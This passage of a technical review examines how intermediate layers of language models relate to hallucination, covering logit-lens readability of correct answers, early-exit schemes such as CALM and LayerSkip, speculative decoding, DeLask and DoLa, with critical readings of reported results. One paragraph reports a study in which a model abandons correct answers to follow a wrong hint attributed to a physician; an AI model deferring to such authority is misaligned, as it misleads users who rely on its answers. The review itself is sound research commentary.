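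For a decoder, the more important result is that the intermediate layer added little information beyond the final output. Given one near miss and one other error, the right answer's rank at the jump identified the near miss 75% to 82% of the time, and its rank in the final output did so 77% to 82% of the time. Both methods require knowing the right answer. The model's confidence in its reply can be used without knowing the answer, but it identified the near miss only 49% to 66% of the time, where chance is 50%.

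### Correct tokens that the model does not select

Ruscio and Thompson tested more directly how often the right answer is readable when the model gets a question wrong. They gave each of eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions with lists of accepted answers. Each prompt began with three worked examples so the model would answer immediately instead of starting with a phrase such as "The answer is". A question counted as a failure if the model's top choice, ignoring punctuation and special tokens, was not the first token of the reference answer.

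For each failure, Ruscio and Thompson compared the correct token with up to eight decoys, which were the first tokens of other answers to the same type of question. For example, if the question asked for a birthplace, the decoys came from other people's birthplaces. The correct token counted as readable if its highest score across the layers between 40% and 90% of the model's depth was higher than every decoy's highest score.

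They repeated this with three readers: the logit lens, a version of the tuned lens, and a probe trained to distinguish correct tokens from decoys. As a control, they trained another probe with randomly chosen tokens labeled as correct. They fitted these readers on 1,500 separate questions.

| Failures readable under | Lowest of the eight models | Highest of the eight models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
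| Logit lens | 23.2% | 41.8% | 36.0% |
| Tuned lens | 33.3% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Probe | 27.2% | 30.8% | 30.2% |
| All three readers | 9.8% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Control probe | 10.0% | 14.9% | 12.6% |

The percentages are shares of each model's failures, which numbered between 358 and 426. Some of the readable cases are due to chance, because a token ranked at random against eight decoys would come first 11% of the time, and the control probe scored close to that. The trained probe beat the control by 14 to 21 percentage points in every model, so these layers contain evidence of the correct answer.

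The three readers differ much less in how many failures they flag as readable than in which ones. All three flagged the same 13.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's failures. That is more than the roughly 5% expected if they were independent, but far below any single reader's rate.

The test is also easier than decoding, because a decoder has to pick the correct token from the whole vocabulary rather than from nine candidates, and because the decoys did not necessarily include the wrong answer the model gave.

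### The selection margin

Ruscio and Thompson describe these failures in terms of the selection margin, the logit of the correct token minus the logit of its strongest rival:

M = z(correct) − z(strongest rival)

In the earlier example, with logits of 5 for Sydney and 4 for Canberra, Canberra's margin is −1. Greedy decoding selects the correct token only if its margin is positive.

Each logit depends on how far the final vector points in the direction that the output map assigns to that token. Ruscio and Thompson call this quantity the token's support. For each failure, they changed the final vector so that the correct token had the median support that correct tokens had in the model's own successful answers. They compared this with several other edits:

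| Edit to the final vector | Failures in which the correct token then ranked first |
|---|---|
| Set the correct token's support to its typical level | 83.0–92.2% |
| Set the rival's support to its typical level | 2.6–7.6% |
| Both | 85.6–96.7% |
| Random change of the same size as the first edit | 0.0–0.6% |
| Remove the direction linked to token frequency | 1.7–5.4% |

The usual problem therefore seems to be weak support for the right token rather than unusually strong support for a wrong one. In 67% to 82% of failures (last row), the model's average final vector already favoured the wrong token, and this preference was stronger for common tokens. Yet removing the direction linked to token frequency corrected few errors. Contrastive decoding would probably do little better if it only cancelled a general preference for common words.

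The first edit requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it is not a remedy for hallucination. Its success also doesn't show that the model knew the answer. Rana's shifts towards random answers worked about as well as shifts towards correct ones, and Ruscio and Thompson's edit would presumably promote many wrong tokens too.

When Ruscio and Thompson applied the edit during generation, the full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0% of failures, even with the right first token. The edit affected only that token, and the model generated the rest as usual. Several answers can also share a first token, as "San Diego" and "San Francisco" do.

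Ruscio and Thompson matched each failure in which the correct answer was readable under the logit lens with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. The edit repaired the readable failures less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 points, although the difference was statistically clear in only five. Five newer Qwen3 models gave a similar result, with gaps of 8 to 31 points. If the model had almost given the readable answers, those failures should have been easier to repair, so readability halfway through the network is a poor guide to how close the correct token is to being selected at the end.

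In each model, Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 cases where one format of a question produced the right answer and another did not. They copied the vector at the start of the last quarter of the layers from the successful run into the failing one. The correct token then ranked first in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the vector came from a different question. Much of the difference between success and failure had therefore arisen before the last quarter of the layers. In such cases, a decoder that only discarded the late layers would have little to recover.

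These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The original code normalised the final vector twice, so the top token it computed matched the model's actual top token in only 16% to 88% of test cases, depending on the model. Ruscio and Thompson fixed this error and withdrew their claim that the edit works in some models and almost never in others. In Qwen2.5 3B, where the edit had seemed to do almost nothing, it now corrects the first token in 90.7% of failures, although they also changed the prompts and the selection of questions. They still consider the comparison of readable and unreadable failures in the eight main models provisional, because the code matched records by question text and some questions appeared twice. The Qwen3 runs don't have this problem.

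### When late layers override an earlier answer

The best evidence that late layers can replace a right answer with a wrong one comes from misleading prompts. Halawi and colleagues gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task, such as labelling reviews as positive or negative, with the labels systematically swapped. They used the logit lens to read the models' answers to new items at intermediate layers. Accuracy in the early layers was similar with correct and swapped labels, but it diverged sharply at what they call a critical layer, after which it improved with correct labels and fell with swapped ones.

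For three of the models, they measured average accuracy over 14 datasets with and without the late layers:

| Model | Swapped labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6B | 37.4% → 47.7% | 65.5% → 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL, 1.5B | 42.0% → 44.6% | 54.2% → 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20B | 45.2% → 46.1% | 61.7% → 62.2% |

Stopping at an earlier layer helped all nine models that Halawi and colleagues tested, but only GPT-J's gain was large. Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models using the tuned lens. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads in the late layers that copy labels from similar examples in the prompt. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J, about 1% of the model's heads, reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with swapped labels by 39%.

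This fits Simhi and colleagues' finding that models make the most errors on facts they have learned when the prompt contains other wrong answers. But choosing between a few labels is easier than recalling a name, and the gain depends on the prompt being misleading. Always stopping GPT-J at layer 16 would raise accuracy by about 10 points on prompts with swapped labels and lower it by about 1.5 points on accurate ones, so average accuracy would rise only if more than about 13% of prompts were misleading.

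Other studies have found that late layers override correct answers in different tasks. *CoRect* (2026) examined 500 cases of conflict between a document and the model's memory. In 282 of them, the reference answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final output, and in 128 of those it lost first place only at the very end. In letter-counting tasks, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that probes can find the correct count in the model's vectors, but the last two layers push the output towards a wrong answer.

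But a misleading prompt can displace the correct answer from the intermediate layers. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Gemma 2 9B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a wrong hint attributed to a board-certified physician. Probes trained on the same model with prompts without hints then did worse than chance, because they found the hinted answer in place of the correct one. The paper concludes that the hint erased the correct answer. A probe trained on prompts with hints might still find some trace of it, but a decoder using the model's ordinary output map probably would not.

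### What a decoder could gain, and which layer it should trust

The results for Llama 3.1 8B give a rough idea of the possible gain. The model ranked the correct first token top on 142 of the 500 PopQA questions, or 28%. A decoder that recovered every failure readable under the logit lens, without spoiling any successes, would raise this to 54%. If it recovered only the failures that all three readers flagged, the figure would be 38%. The gain in complete answers would be smaller, because even when Ruscio and Thompson supplied the correct first token, fewer than half of this model's answers came out right. The gain may differ in larger models, since none of these studies of factual recall tested a model with more than 14 billion parameters.

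Even this gain requires the decoder to know when to prefer an earlier layer. Suppose, with invented readings, that the top tokens for two questions are:

| Layer | Capital of Australia | Capital of Canada |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Canberra | Toronto |
| 26 | Sydney | Ottawa |
| 32 (last) | Sydney | Ottawa |

Reading the answer from layer 20 corrects the first answer but makes the second wrong. In both cases, one city replaces another, and the rankings don't distinguish the mistaken replacement from the correct one. A count like the one in *CoRect* includes only cases similar to the Australian one, so we can't use it to determine whether switching layers would help overall.

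Choosing one layer for all questions would not solve this. Halawi and colleagues found the critical layer around layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B but between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 2 7B. Gupta and colleagues found that the depth varies between tokens of the same answer. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that candidates for the same position also rise at different layers.

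A decoder could instead use the change in each token's probability from layer to layer, which it can measure without being given the correct answer. Wu and colleagues observed that the probabilities of factual tokens tend to rise sharply in the higher layers. But in their example, where Llama 2 7B is about to name Sun Yat-sen, the probabilities of "Li", "Ma", "Lin" and "Chen" rise sharply along with that of "Sun", so the rise distinguishes names from other words but doesn't identify the correct name.

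## Early exit and layer skipping

Early exit, the simplest way to use an intermediate layer, takes the next token from that layer and skips the later ones. Developers proposed it to make models faster, and the few relevant tests suggest that it usually causes more errors. If the full model checks every early token with a rule that preserves its own output distribution, the hallucination rate stays the same as the full model's. One method that weakens selected late layers has small reported gains in accuracy, but its results are inconsistent.

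### The confidence test and the missing states

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, developed an influential version of early exit, known as CALM. It produces each token as follows:

1. The model runs one layer, and the output map turns the resulting vector into probabilities.
2. The software computes a confidence score, for example the top token's probability minus the runner-up's.
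3. If the score reaches the exit threshold, the software outputs the top token and skips the remaining layers.
4. If not, the model runs the next layer and the software repeats the test. At the last layer it always outputs the top token.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and an early layer gives Sydney 90% and Canberra 10%. The score is 0.8, so the software outputs Sydney, even if the later layers would have changed the answer to Canberra. The score estimates whether the later layers would agree with the early one, not whether the answer is true.

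Schuster and colleagues also tried two scores that take less computation. One is the similarity between the vectors from two consecutive layers, and the other comes from a small classifier trained to predict whether the early token matches the final one. The gap between the top two probabilities allowed the most skipping. Google Research's *Accelerating text generation with Confident Adaptive Language Modeling (CALM)* instead describes that score as the top probability alone, but the choice seems to matter little. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) found that such measures gave results within about two percentage points of one another.

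Early exit also leaves some earlier tokens without the vectors that attention needs when the model processes later tokens. For each new token, the attention block in layer 6 uses the vectors that earlier tokens had after layer 5. A token that exited at layer 3 has no such vector. CALM copies that token's last computed vector to all the layers it skipped, and each of those layers computes its attention keys and values from the copy.

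To measure the harm from copying alone, Schuster and colleagues used an ideal exit rule, which stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the final layer's. Under this rule, only the copied vectors could make the output differ from the full model's. On news summaries, an 8-layer model used an average of 1.53 layers per token and scored 38.24 for overlap with reference summaries, compared with 38.32 for the full model. Copying the keys and values themselves, instead of recomputing them at each layer, lowered the score to 23.02.

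These results may not carry over to current chatbots. Schuster and colleagues used T5, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The encoder always runs in full, and even the first decoder layer can use its final output. Most current models have no encoder, so a token that exits halfway up can use only what the lower half of the network has computed from the prompt. Schuster and colleagues also trained their model to make predictions at every layer, while ordinary models are trained to predict only from the last.

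### What CALM guarantees

The exit threshold determines how many early-exit tokens differ from the full model's. CALM sets it with a statistical test on sample prompts and guarantees with 95% confidence that the average difference between the early-exit text and the full model's text stays within a chosen tolerance. The guarantee holds only if later prompts resemble the sample.

The guarantee concerns similarity of wording, so it allows factual changes. The reference summaries in the news dataset average 82 tokens. With a tolerance of 0.1, about eight tokens in a summary of that length could differ from the full model's, and those eight might include the main name and date.

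CALM can instead limit how much the output's score against reference answers falls. This is closer to a limit on errors, but it requires those answers and depends on how much a wrong name lowers the score. For questions about a supplied paragraph, tolerating a drop of 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale let the model use an average of 1.65 of its 8 layers.

CALM can also lower its threshold as the text gets longer, because an early mistake has more text after it to affect:

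threshold at token t = 0.9 × λ + 0.1 × exp(−τ × t/N)

Here λ is the base threshold, N is the maximum length and τ is the rate of decline. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, the threshold falls from 0.82 at the start to about 0.72 at the end. This decline suits snowballing, in which early errors lead to later ones. But factual-nucleus sampling is based on nearly the opposite assumption, that later words in a sentence carry more factual risk. A biography that ends with a date of death would get the least computation on that date, where a wrong token makes the statement false.

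### Drafting early and checking with the full model

LayerSkip, a 2024 method from researchers at Meta, combines early exit with a check by the full model. It first trains the model further, randomly dropping layers (later ones more often) and teaching every layer to work with the same output map. In a process called self-speculative decoding, the early layers then draft several tokens and the remaining layers check them. Checking is fast because the full model can process all the drafted tokens in one pass, whereas generating them would take one pass per token.

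The extra training changes the model's weights, but self-speculative decoding doesn't require it. *CLaSp* drafts by skipping some layers of an unmodified model and reports that Llama 3 models run 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. *LayerSkip* and *CLaSp* both aim to speed up decoding without changing the model's output.

Suppose the draft gives token v a probability of q(v) and the full model gives it p(v). The standard rule for speculative decoding accepts a drafted token with probability

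min(1, p(v) / q(v))

If the software rejects the token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(v) − q(v)). The replacement is therefore always a token whose draft probability q(v) was lower than p(v).

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the early layers give Sydney 90% and Canberra 10%, while the full model gives them 60% and 40%. The software accepts Sydney with probability two-thirds (60/90) and always accepts Canberra. If it rejects Sydney, it replaces it with Canberra.

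| Drafted token | How often | Output is Sydney | Output is Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Canberra | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 60% | 40% |

The totals equal the full model's probabilities, and the same holds for any number of tokens. Accepted drafts produce token v with probability min(p(v), q(v)), and replacements supply the rest of p(v). Since every token has the right distribution given the text before it, so does the whole answer. *On-the-Fly Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM Inference Acceleration* (2024) also describes checking as leaving the original output distribution unchanged.

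The expected rates of hallucination, abstention and fabrication are therefore the same as the full model's. In the example, the answer is wrong 60% of the time with or without drafting. Sampling directly from the early layers would make it wrong 90% of the time, and CALM's rule with a threshold of 0.7 would make it wrong every time.

Individual answers can still differ, because drafting uses up random numbers in a different order. In the instructions for *LayerSkip*, the method's public code, Facebook Research promises identical output only when sampling is turned off. The software then accepts a drafted token only if it matches the full model's top token, and the code includes a script that compares the output with the full model's. Some other systems use looser acceptance rules to gain speed. The proof does not cover these rules, so those systems' hallucination rates could differ from the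 full model's.

### Errors when nothing checks the early token

Few studies directly measure factual errors under early exit, and fewer still seem to measure the fabrication rate. Kaplan's experiment comes closest, although it tested arithmetic rather than factual recall. Kaplan left the weights of three models unchanged and trained a readout, a version of the tuned lens, to predict the next token from halfway through each network. If the readout's top token had a probability above a threshold, the software output that token. Otherwise, the model ran its remaining layers.

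Each model then answered 60 word problems that Kaplan had not used to train the readout. The table shows the number of correct answers, with the share of tokens that exited early in brackets:

| Model | All layers | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60 | 10 (55%) | 11 (46%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60 | 12 (69%) | 34 (57%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | 28 (78%) | 40 (74%) |

In one problem, a car travels 75 miles on 5 gallons. The full model answered 15 miles per gallon. With early exit, the output began with a plausible explanation, then included "Miles: 1000", a figure not in the question, and ended in repetition.

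The usual measure of quality did not reflect these failures. Kaplan counted an early token as acceptable if top-p sampling from the full model, with a threshold of 0.9, could have produced it. For Qwen2.5 7B at an exit threshold of 0.7, 87.4% of tokens were acceptable, the highest share among seven kinds of text, yet the model solved only 12 of the 60 problems. An answer had roughly 200 tokens, of which perhaps five determined whether it was right. The full model may also spread its probability over many digits just before a number, which makes the measure especially lenient where accuracy matters most.

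Setting the threshold with that measure would have been worse. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the lowest threshold at which 90% of early arithmetic tokens were acceptable was 0.30. At that threshold, 96% of tokens would exit early. Even at a threshold of 0.85, the model lost 49 of its 60 correct answers.

Kaplan argues that early exit would cause similar errors in ordinary prose, such as a wrong date or name, and that nobody would notice because most prose has no answer key. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Some of the wrong answers may also have been incoherent rather than false, and many definitions of hallucination exclude arithmetic mistakes. One could test this directly by asking a model about real and invented people at several exit thresholds.

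A better readout might reduce the losses. Replacing the readout's matrix with a small neural network raised the share of acceptable tokens on new answers only from 63.8% to 64.5%, while accuracy on the training data reached 95.4%. Kaplan concludes that the intermediate vector lacks the necessary information. But too little training data could also explain the large gap between training and test accuracy, since Kaplan collected only 60 prompts of each kind.

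The full model had to run occasionally to keep the text coherent. When Kaplan forced every token to exit at layer 12 of 24 in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the text stayed coherent for a median of about eight tokens. The readout had been trained on text from the full model, so each poor token made its next prediction less reliable. Retraining it on the degraded text extended the coherent stretch to only nine tokens. This failure resembles snowballing, except that the text becomes incoherent rather than consistently false.

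*Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (2024) found that, in German-to-English translation, nouns and proper nouns tended to have earlier optimal exit layers than punctuation and words such as "the". Early exit might do less harm if the model used more layers for names and dates than for grammar. However, the names in this task were already in the source sentence, so the model did not have to recall them. Kaplan's exit in Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 16, was earlier than the layer (about 20) where Gupta and colleagues typically saw recalled facts emerge in Llama 3 8B.

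On a laptop, Qwen2.5 7B ran only 1.30 to 1.35 times as fast when 52% to 60% of its tokens exited early. At a similar exit rate in the arithmetic test, the model lost 26 of its 60 correct answers. Checked drafting in *CLaSp* gave at least as large a speed-up without that loss, though on different models and hardware. Accepting tokens unchecked saves the computation needed to check them. But when a model serves a single user, its speed is usually limited mainly by how fast the hardware can read the weights, and checked drafting also reduces the time spent reading them.

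### Newer models have fewer layers to spare

Early exit saves time only if the later layers often change the prediction very little. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested this with an exit rule that no real decoder could use, because it requires running the whole model first. For each token, the software ran every layer, found the first one whose logits were sufficiently similar to the final ones, and output that layer's top token. No vectors were missing, since no layers were skipped.

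For each model and test, Wei and colleagues chose the similarity threshold at which the model skipped the most layers while losing at most five percentage points of accuracy. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy, MMLU | Layers skipped, MMLU | Accuracy, GSM8K | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
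| Llama 2 7B | 41% → 38% | 4.69% | 21% → 17% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% → 52% | 0.18% | 37% → 33% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% → 73% | 0.32% | 85% → 82% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24% → 24% | 0.00% | 53% → 53% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% → 39% | 0.10% | 54% → 51% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74% → 69% | 7.26% | 61% → 57% | 4.48% |

Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B both have 32 layers. On MMLU, Llama 2 skipped an average of 1.5 layers per token, while Llama 3 skipped about 0.06. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training has left newer models with fewer redundant layers. However, GPT-OSS 20B skipped more layers than Llama 2 7B, despite being much newer.

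The test used only 100 prompts from each dataset, so a three-point loss means three fewer correct answers overall. Qwen2 7B scored 24% on MMLU, about the same as guessing among four options, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring for that model. The experiment also measured accuracy, not fabrication. In multiple choice, the model cannot invent an answer outside the options, and a wrong answer in GSM8K is usually a reasoning error.

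Wei and colleagues call their result an upper bound on what early exit can achieve, but the bound applies only to rules based on similar logits. A rule that stopped as soon as the top token matched the final one, like the ideal rule in the CALM experiment, would reproduce greedy decoding exactly and probably skip more layers. A real decoder cannot detect this match without running the remaining layers, so it would either exit too soon on some tokens or run layers it didn't need.

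Training a model for early exit also helps. Wei and colleagues gave each model a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of layers skipped with the similarity of the predictions. Llama 3 8B scored 0.46, and a version trained with LayerSkip scored 0.54, slightly above Llama 2 7B's 0.52. Larger models generally scored higher. After instruction tuning, a smaller Qwen3 model's logits took more layers to resemble the final ones. Adding early exit to an ordinary instruction-tuned model is therefore likely to save little computation or change many answers.

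### Creativity and errors in *Shakespearean Sparks*

One study nevertheless recommends early layers. In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) sampled 50 answers per trivia question from each layer they tested in four Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They measured hallucination by the error rate and creativity by how much the correct answers differed in meaning. They combined the two with equal weights to find the layer with the best balance.

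He, Zhang and Cheng report that creativity and hallucination rise together, and that the layer that best balances creativity and accuracy tends to come early in larger models. That layer doesn't necessarily have the lowest error rate, because when the two are weighted equally, greater variety among the correct answers can make up for a higher share of wrong ones. They conclude that earlier layers give more creative output and deeper layers more accurate output, so the deeper ones are the better choice for reducing false statements.

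It is also unclear how useful variety among correct answers is in a trivia quiz. Most trivia questions have one right answer, so the variety probably consists largely of added detail or different wording. An error rate also counts incoherent text from an early layer the same way as a fluent falsehood.

A more basic problem is that the paper describes drawing the answers "using speculative decoding". If the full model checked the drafts by the exact rule, every exit layer would give the same distribution of answers, and any difference between layers would be due to chance. If the software accepted the drafts unchecked, the comparison measures early exit.

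The instructions released with the code, *HCL-Spark*, do not make clear whether the answers were unchecked drafts. They describe taking the answers by an early-exit strategy, which suggests that they were. But they also credit LayerSkip's code, whose self-speculative mode drafts at a chosen exit layer and then checks the draft. Differences between individual answers would not show that the check was off, because the researchers sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and 1, where LayerSkip does not guarantee identical answers. The consistent trend across layers is easier to explain if the drafts were unchecked, but this is worth confirming in the scripts before relying on the result.

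The reported best layer is also inconsistent. For Llama 3 8B, it is layer 8 in a figure caption and layer 6 in the text, but layer 30 has the highest balance score. Layer 30 is almost at the end of the 32-layer model, so its score is little evidence for exiting early. The code's instructions also refer to versions of the models that had received LayerSkip's extra training, so the results may not apply to ordinary Llama models.

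### Hallucination by layer in models that read images

In models that take images as well as text, shallow layers also give the least accurate answers. In *Spotlight and Shadow*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used successive layers of two models to answer POPE's questions about objects in pictures. The hallucination rate peaked in the shallow layers, at 60.87% for LLaVA-1.5 and 44.44% for LLaVA-NeXT. With ordinary greedy decoding from the last layer, the models answered about 81% and 84% of the questions correctly.

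Wu, Jin and colleagues argue that shallow layers have not yet connected the image to the words and rely on typical language patterns instead. Another possibility is that the output map misreads those layers, as the logit lens does in text-only models. Random answers to POPE's yes-or-no questions would be wrong half the time. The error rates of 44% and 61% are close enough to chance to suggest that the shallow layers contained little usable evidence, or that the output map could not read it.

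In the deeper layers, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate fell fairly steadily towards the last layer, but LLaVA-NeXT's rose again near the end. Accuracy at recognising objects peaked at layer 25 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 17 in LLaVA-NeXT, then fell by 4.45% and 11.12%, respectively. Exiting near the peak might therefore reduce errors in LLaVA-NeXT. However, this is a pattern in average accuracy on one kind of question. Wu, Jin and colleagues do not propose stopping there, and their method still uses the final layer's predictions.

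### Weakening selected layers with DeLask

If some late layers introduce errors, a decoder could skip those layers and keep the rest. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), removing certain deeper layers from Llama 3 8B improved its score on TruthfulQA. The paper's method, DeLask, tries to choose such layers separately for each token:

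1. The software applies the output map after each layer in the second half of the network, except the last.
2. It computes how each layer changed the probabilities: Δ(ℓ) = p(ℓ) − p(ℓ−1).
3. It measures whether the latest change continues or reverses the one before it, using the cosine similarity c of Δ(ℓ) and Δ(ℓ−1). A value of 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite direction.
4. If c is below a threshold, −0.15 in the best setting, it mixes the layer's vector with the previous layer's: h(ℓ) ← α h(ℓ) + (1−α) h(ℓ−1).

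The weight α is the sigmoid of β × c, where β is a constant and the sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Since each layer adds its output to the running vector, step 4 effectively multiplies that output by α, so DeLask weakens a layer instead of skipping it.

The formula is meant to weaken a layer more when the reversal is stronger, but in the best setting β is 0.01, which keeps α between 0.497 and 0.500. Every flagged layer therefore contributes about half its normal output, however strong the reversal.

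| Test | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 39.7% → 41.7% | 33.5% → 35.0% |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 57.1% → 58.8% | 51.1% → 52.3% |
| FACTOR, news | 67.5% → 68.6% | 64.8% → 66.0% |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 57.8% → 58.7% | 55.8% → 57.9% |
| TriviaQA | 71.6% → 72.7% | 63.3% → 64.3% |

TruthfulQA and FACTOR score only text that someone else wrote. TriviaQA is the most relevant test in the table because the model writes its own answers, and both models gained about one point on it. Li, You and colleagues do not report abstentions, so the results don't show how many of the remaining questions received false answers.

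The reported gains on TruthfulQA are probably too high, because Li, You and colleagues tried nine combinations of the threshold and β on that benchmark and used the best one for the main results. The average gain in MC1 across all nine was 0.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the best. Accuracy also depends on the choice of layers. When DeLask started at layer 4 instead of layer 16, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.8%, well below that of the unmodified model.

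The scores also seem unreliable. Changing β from 0.01 to 0.001 alters α by at most about 0.002, which should make almost no difference. Yet MC2 fell from 58.8% to 56.6%, which puts DeLask below the unmodified model. The unmodified model's MC1 is 39.7% in the main results but 27.7% in the comparison of settings.

Even if the gains are real, a reversal does not reliably indicate an error, because a late layer can correct a mistake as well as introduce one. DeLask would weaken both kinds of layer, so it can help only if harmful reversals outnumber useful ones.

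DeLask would also make the model slower, because it runs every layer and applies the output map after more than half of them. Kaplan estimates that each use of the output map in Llama 3.1 8B takes as much computation as 2.5 layers. DeLask needs about 18 extra uses per token, which adds the equivalent of about 45 layers to a model that has 32.

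## DoLa: subtracting an earlier layer's predictions

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, runs the full model, unlike early exit, and subtracts an earlier layer's prediction from the final layer's. In the original 2023 tests, three of four LLaMA models gave fewer false answers with DoLa. Most newer models gain little or nothing from it. In at least one of them, the earlier layer's prediction is so close to uniform that subtracting it rarely changes which token ranks first.

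### How DoLa chooses a token

The method rests on the idea that later layers add factual knowledge to a prediction that earlier layers have only made plausible. Asked for the capital of Washington State, a model might favour Seattle at every depth because a city's name fits the sentence, while Olympia gains probability only in the later layers. Chuang and colleagues therefore give more credit to tokens that gained probability late. For each new token:

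1. The model runs all its layers. The software applies the output map to the last layer and to a group of candidate layers, which are the even-numbered layers in one part of the network, such as its upper half.
2. It measures how far each candidate's probabilities are from the last layer's and picks the candidate that is furthest away.
3. It discards every token whose probability in the last layer is less than 0.1 times the top token's. This is the plausibility constraint from ordinary contrastive decoding.
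4. It scores each remaining token v as log q_last(v) − log q_early(v), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

When the model writes text, the software also applies a repetition penalty of 1.2. The distance in step 2 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions p and q with their average m:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p(v) log[p(v)/m(v)] + ½ Σ q(v) log[q(v)/m(v)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that the two layers give these probabilities for the capital of Washington State:

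| Next token | Last layer | Earlier layer | Ratio | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.125 | 0.18 |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.65 |
| Tacoma | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.16 |

The cut-off is 0.045, so Tacoma just passes, and we can assume no other token does. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities, so DoLa's final probabilities are the ratios divided by their sum. Greedy decoding would produce Seattle, but DoLa produces Olympia.

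The same rule can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If the last layer gave Olympia a probability of 0.80 and Seattle 0.10, and the earlier layer gave them 0.60 and 0.02, the ratios would be 1.3 and 5, and DoLa would choose Seattle. The method helps only if the probabilities of correct tokens tend to grow by a larger factor in the later layers than those of competing wrong tokens.

Chuang and colleagues support the layer-choice rule with evidence that predictions of names and dates keep changing until late in the network, while predictions of words such as "the" settle early. In news sentences with labelled names, the layer whose prediction differed most from LLaMA-7B's final one was layer 0 for 76% of ordinary tokens but only 36% of name tokens. For 59% of name tokens, it was layer 20 or later. This shows that the model uses more of its layers to predict names, but it does so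 for wrong names as well as right ones.

### Results on the first LLaMA models

The main experiments used the four sizes of the original LLaMA. The first three columns of results below come from the open-ended version of TruthfulQA:

| Model | True answers | Refusals | True and informative | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4% → 42.1% | 2.9% → 0.6% | 26.9% → 40.8% | 25.6% → 32.2% |
| LLaMA-13B | 38.8% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 2.1% | 32.4% → 44.6% | 28.3% → 28.9% |
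| LLaMA-33B | 62.5% → 56.4% | 38.1% → 8.2% | 31.7% → 49.1% | 31.7% → 30.5% |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2% → 54.3% | 19.1% → 4.8% | 34.8% → 49.2% | 30.8% → 31.1% |

DoLa's main result was a gain of 12 to 17 points in the combined score for truth and informativeness. LLaMA-33B had the largest gain, but its share of false answers also rose, from 37.5% to 43.6%. With DoLa, this model refused much less often, and its share of true but uninformative answers fell by about 23 points. On balance, roughly three-quarters of that drop became true, informative answers and a quarter became false ones. For example, LLaMA-33B originally declined to comment when asked about the effects of red shoes, but with DoLa it replied that red shoes make it harder to hide.

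The result for LLaMA-7B is better evidence that DoLa can correct errors, because that model rarely refused even without DoLa and its share of true answers still rose by almost 12 points. Its MC1 score also rose by 6.6 points, while the other three models' scores changed by between −1.2 and +0.6 points. On FACTOR, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 3.7 points.

DoLa also worked on MPT-7B, a model outside the LLaMA family, raising its share of true answers from 37.3% to 53.4%. It made the much smaller GPT-2 Medium worse, lowering its score on FACTOR's news passages from 41.0% to 22.2%, slightly below what guessing among the four options would achieve. Chuang and colleagues suggest that small models hold too little factual knowledge for the differences between their layers to be useful.

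One comparison in the DoLa paper casts doubt on the explanation that DoLa brings out factual knowledge that emerges in later layers. It tests a version that always subtracts the prediction from layer 0, which holds only the embedding of the latest token. That layer contains nothing about the rest of the question, so it can't supply a plausible but mistaken answer to subtract. Yet this version's MC1 score was within a point of full DoLa's for all four models, and higher for LLaMA-33B (31.4% against 30.5%). At least on this measure, DoLa's gain doesn't seem to require the proposed mechanism.

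The best layers also depended on the task. In validation, layers in the upper part of the network worked best for TruthfulQA, while layers in the lower part worked best for FACTOR and reasoning problems. Someone deploying a chatbot, which receives a mixture of questions, would have to choose one setting for all of them or find a way to switch.

### When the earlier layer predicts almost nothing

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, looked at what DoLa actually subtracts in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Using 1,000 trivia prompts, they measured the entropy of the predictions, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly:

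H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

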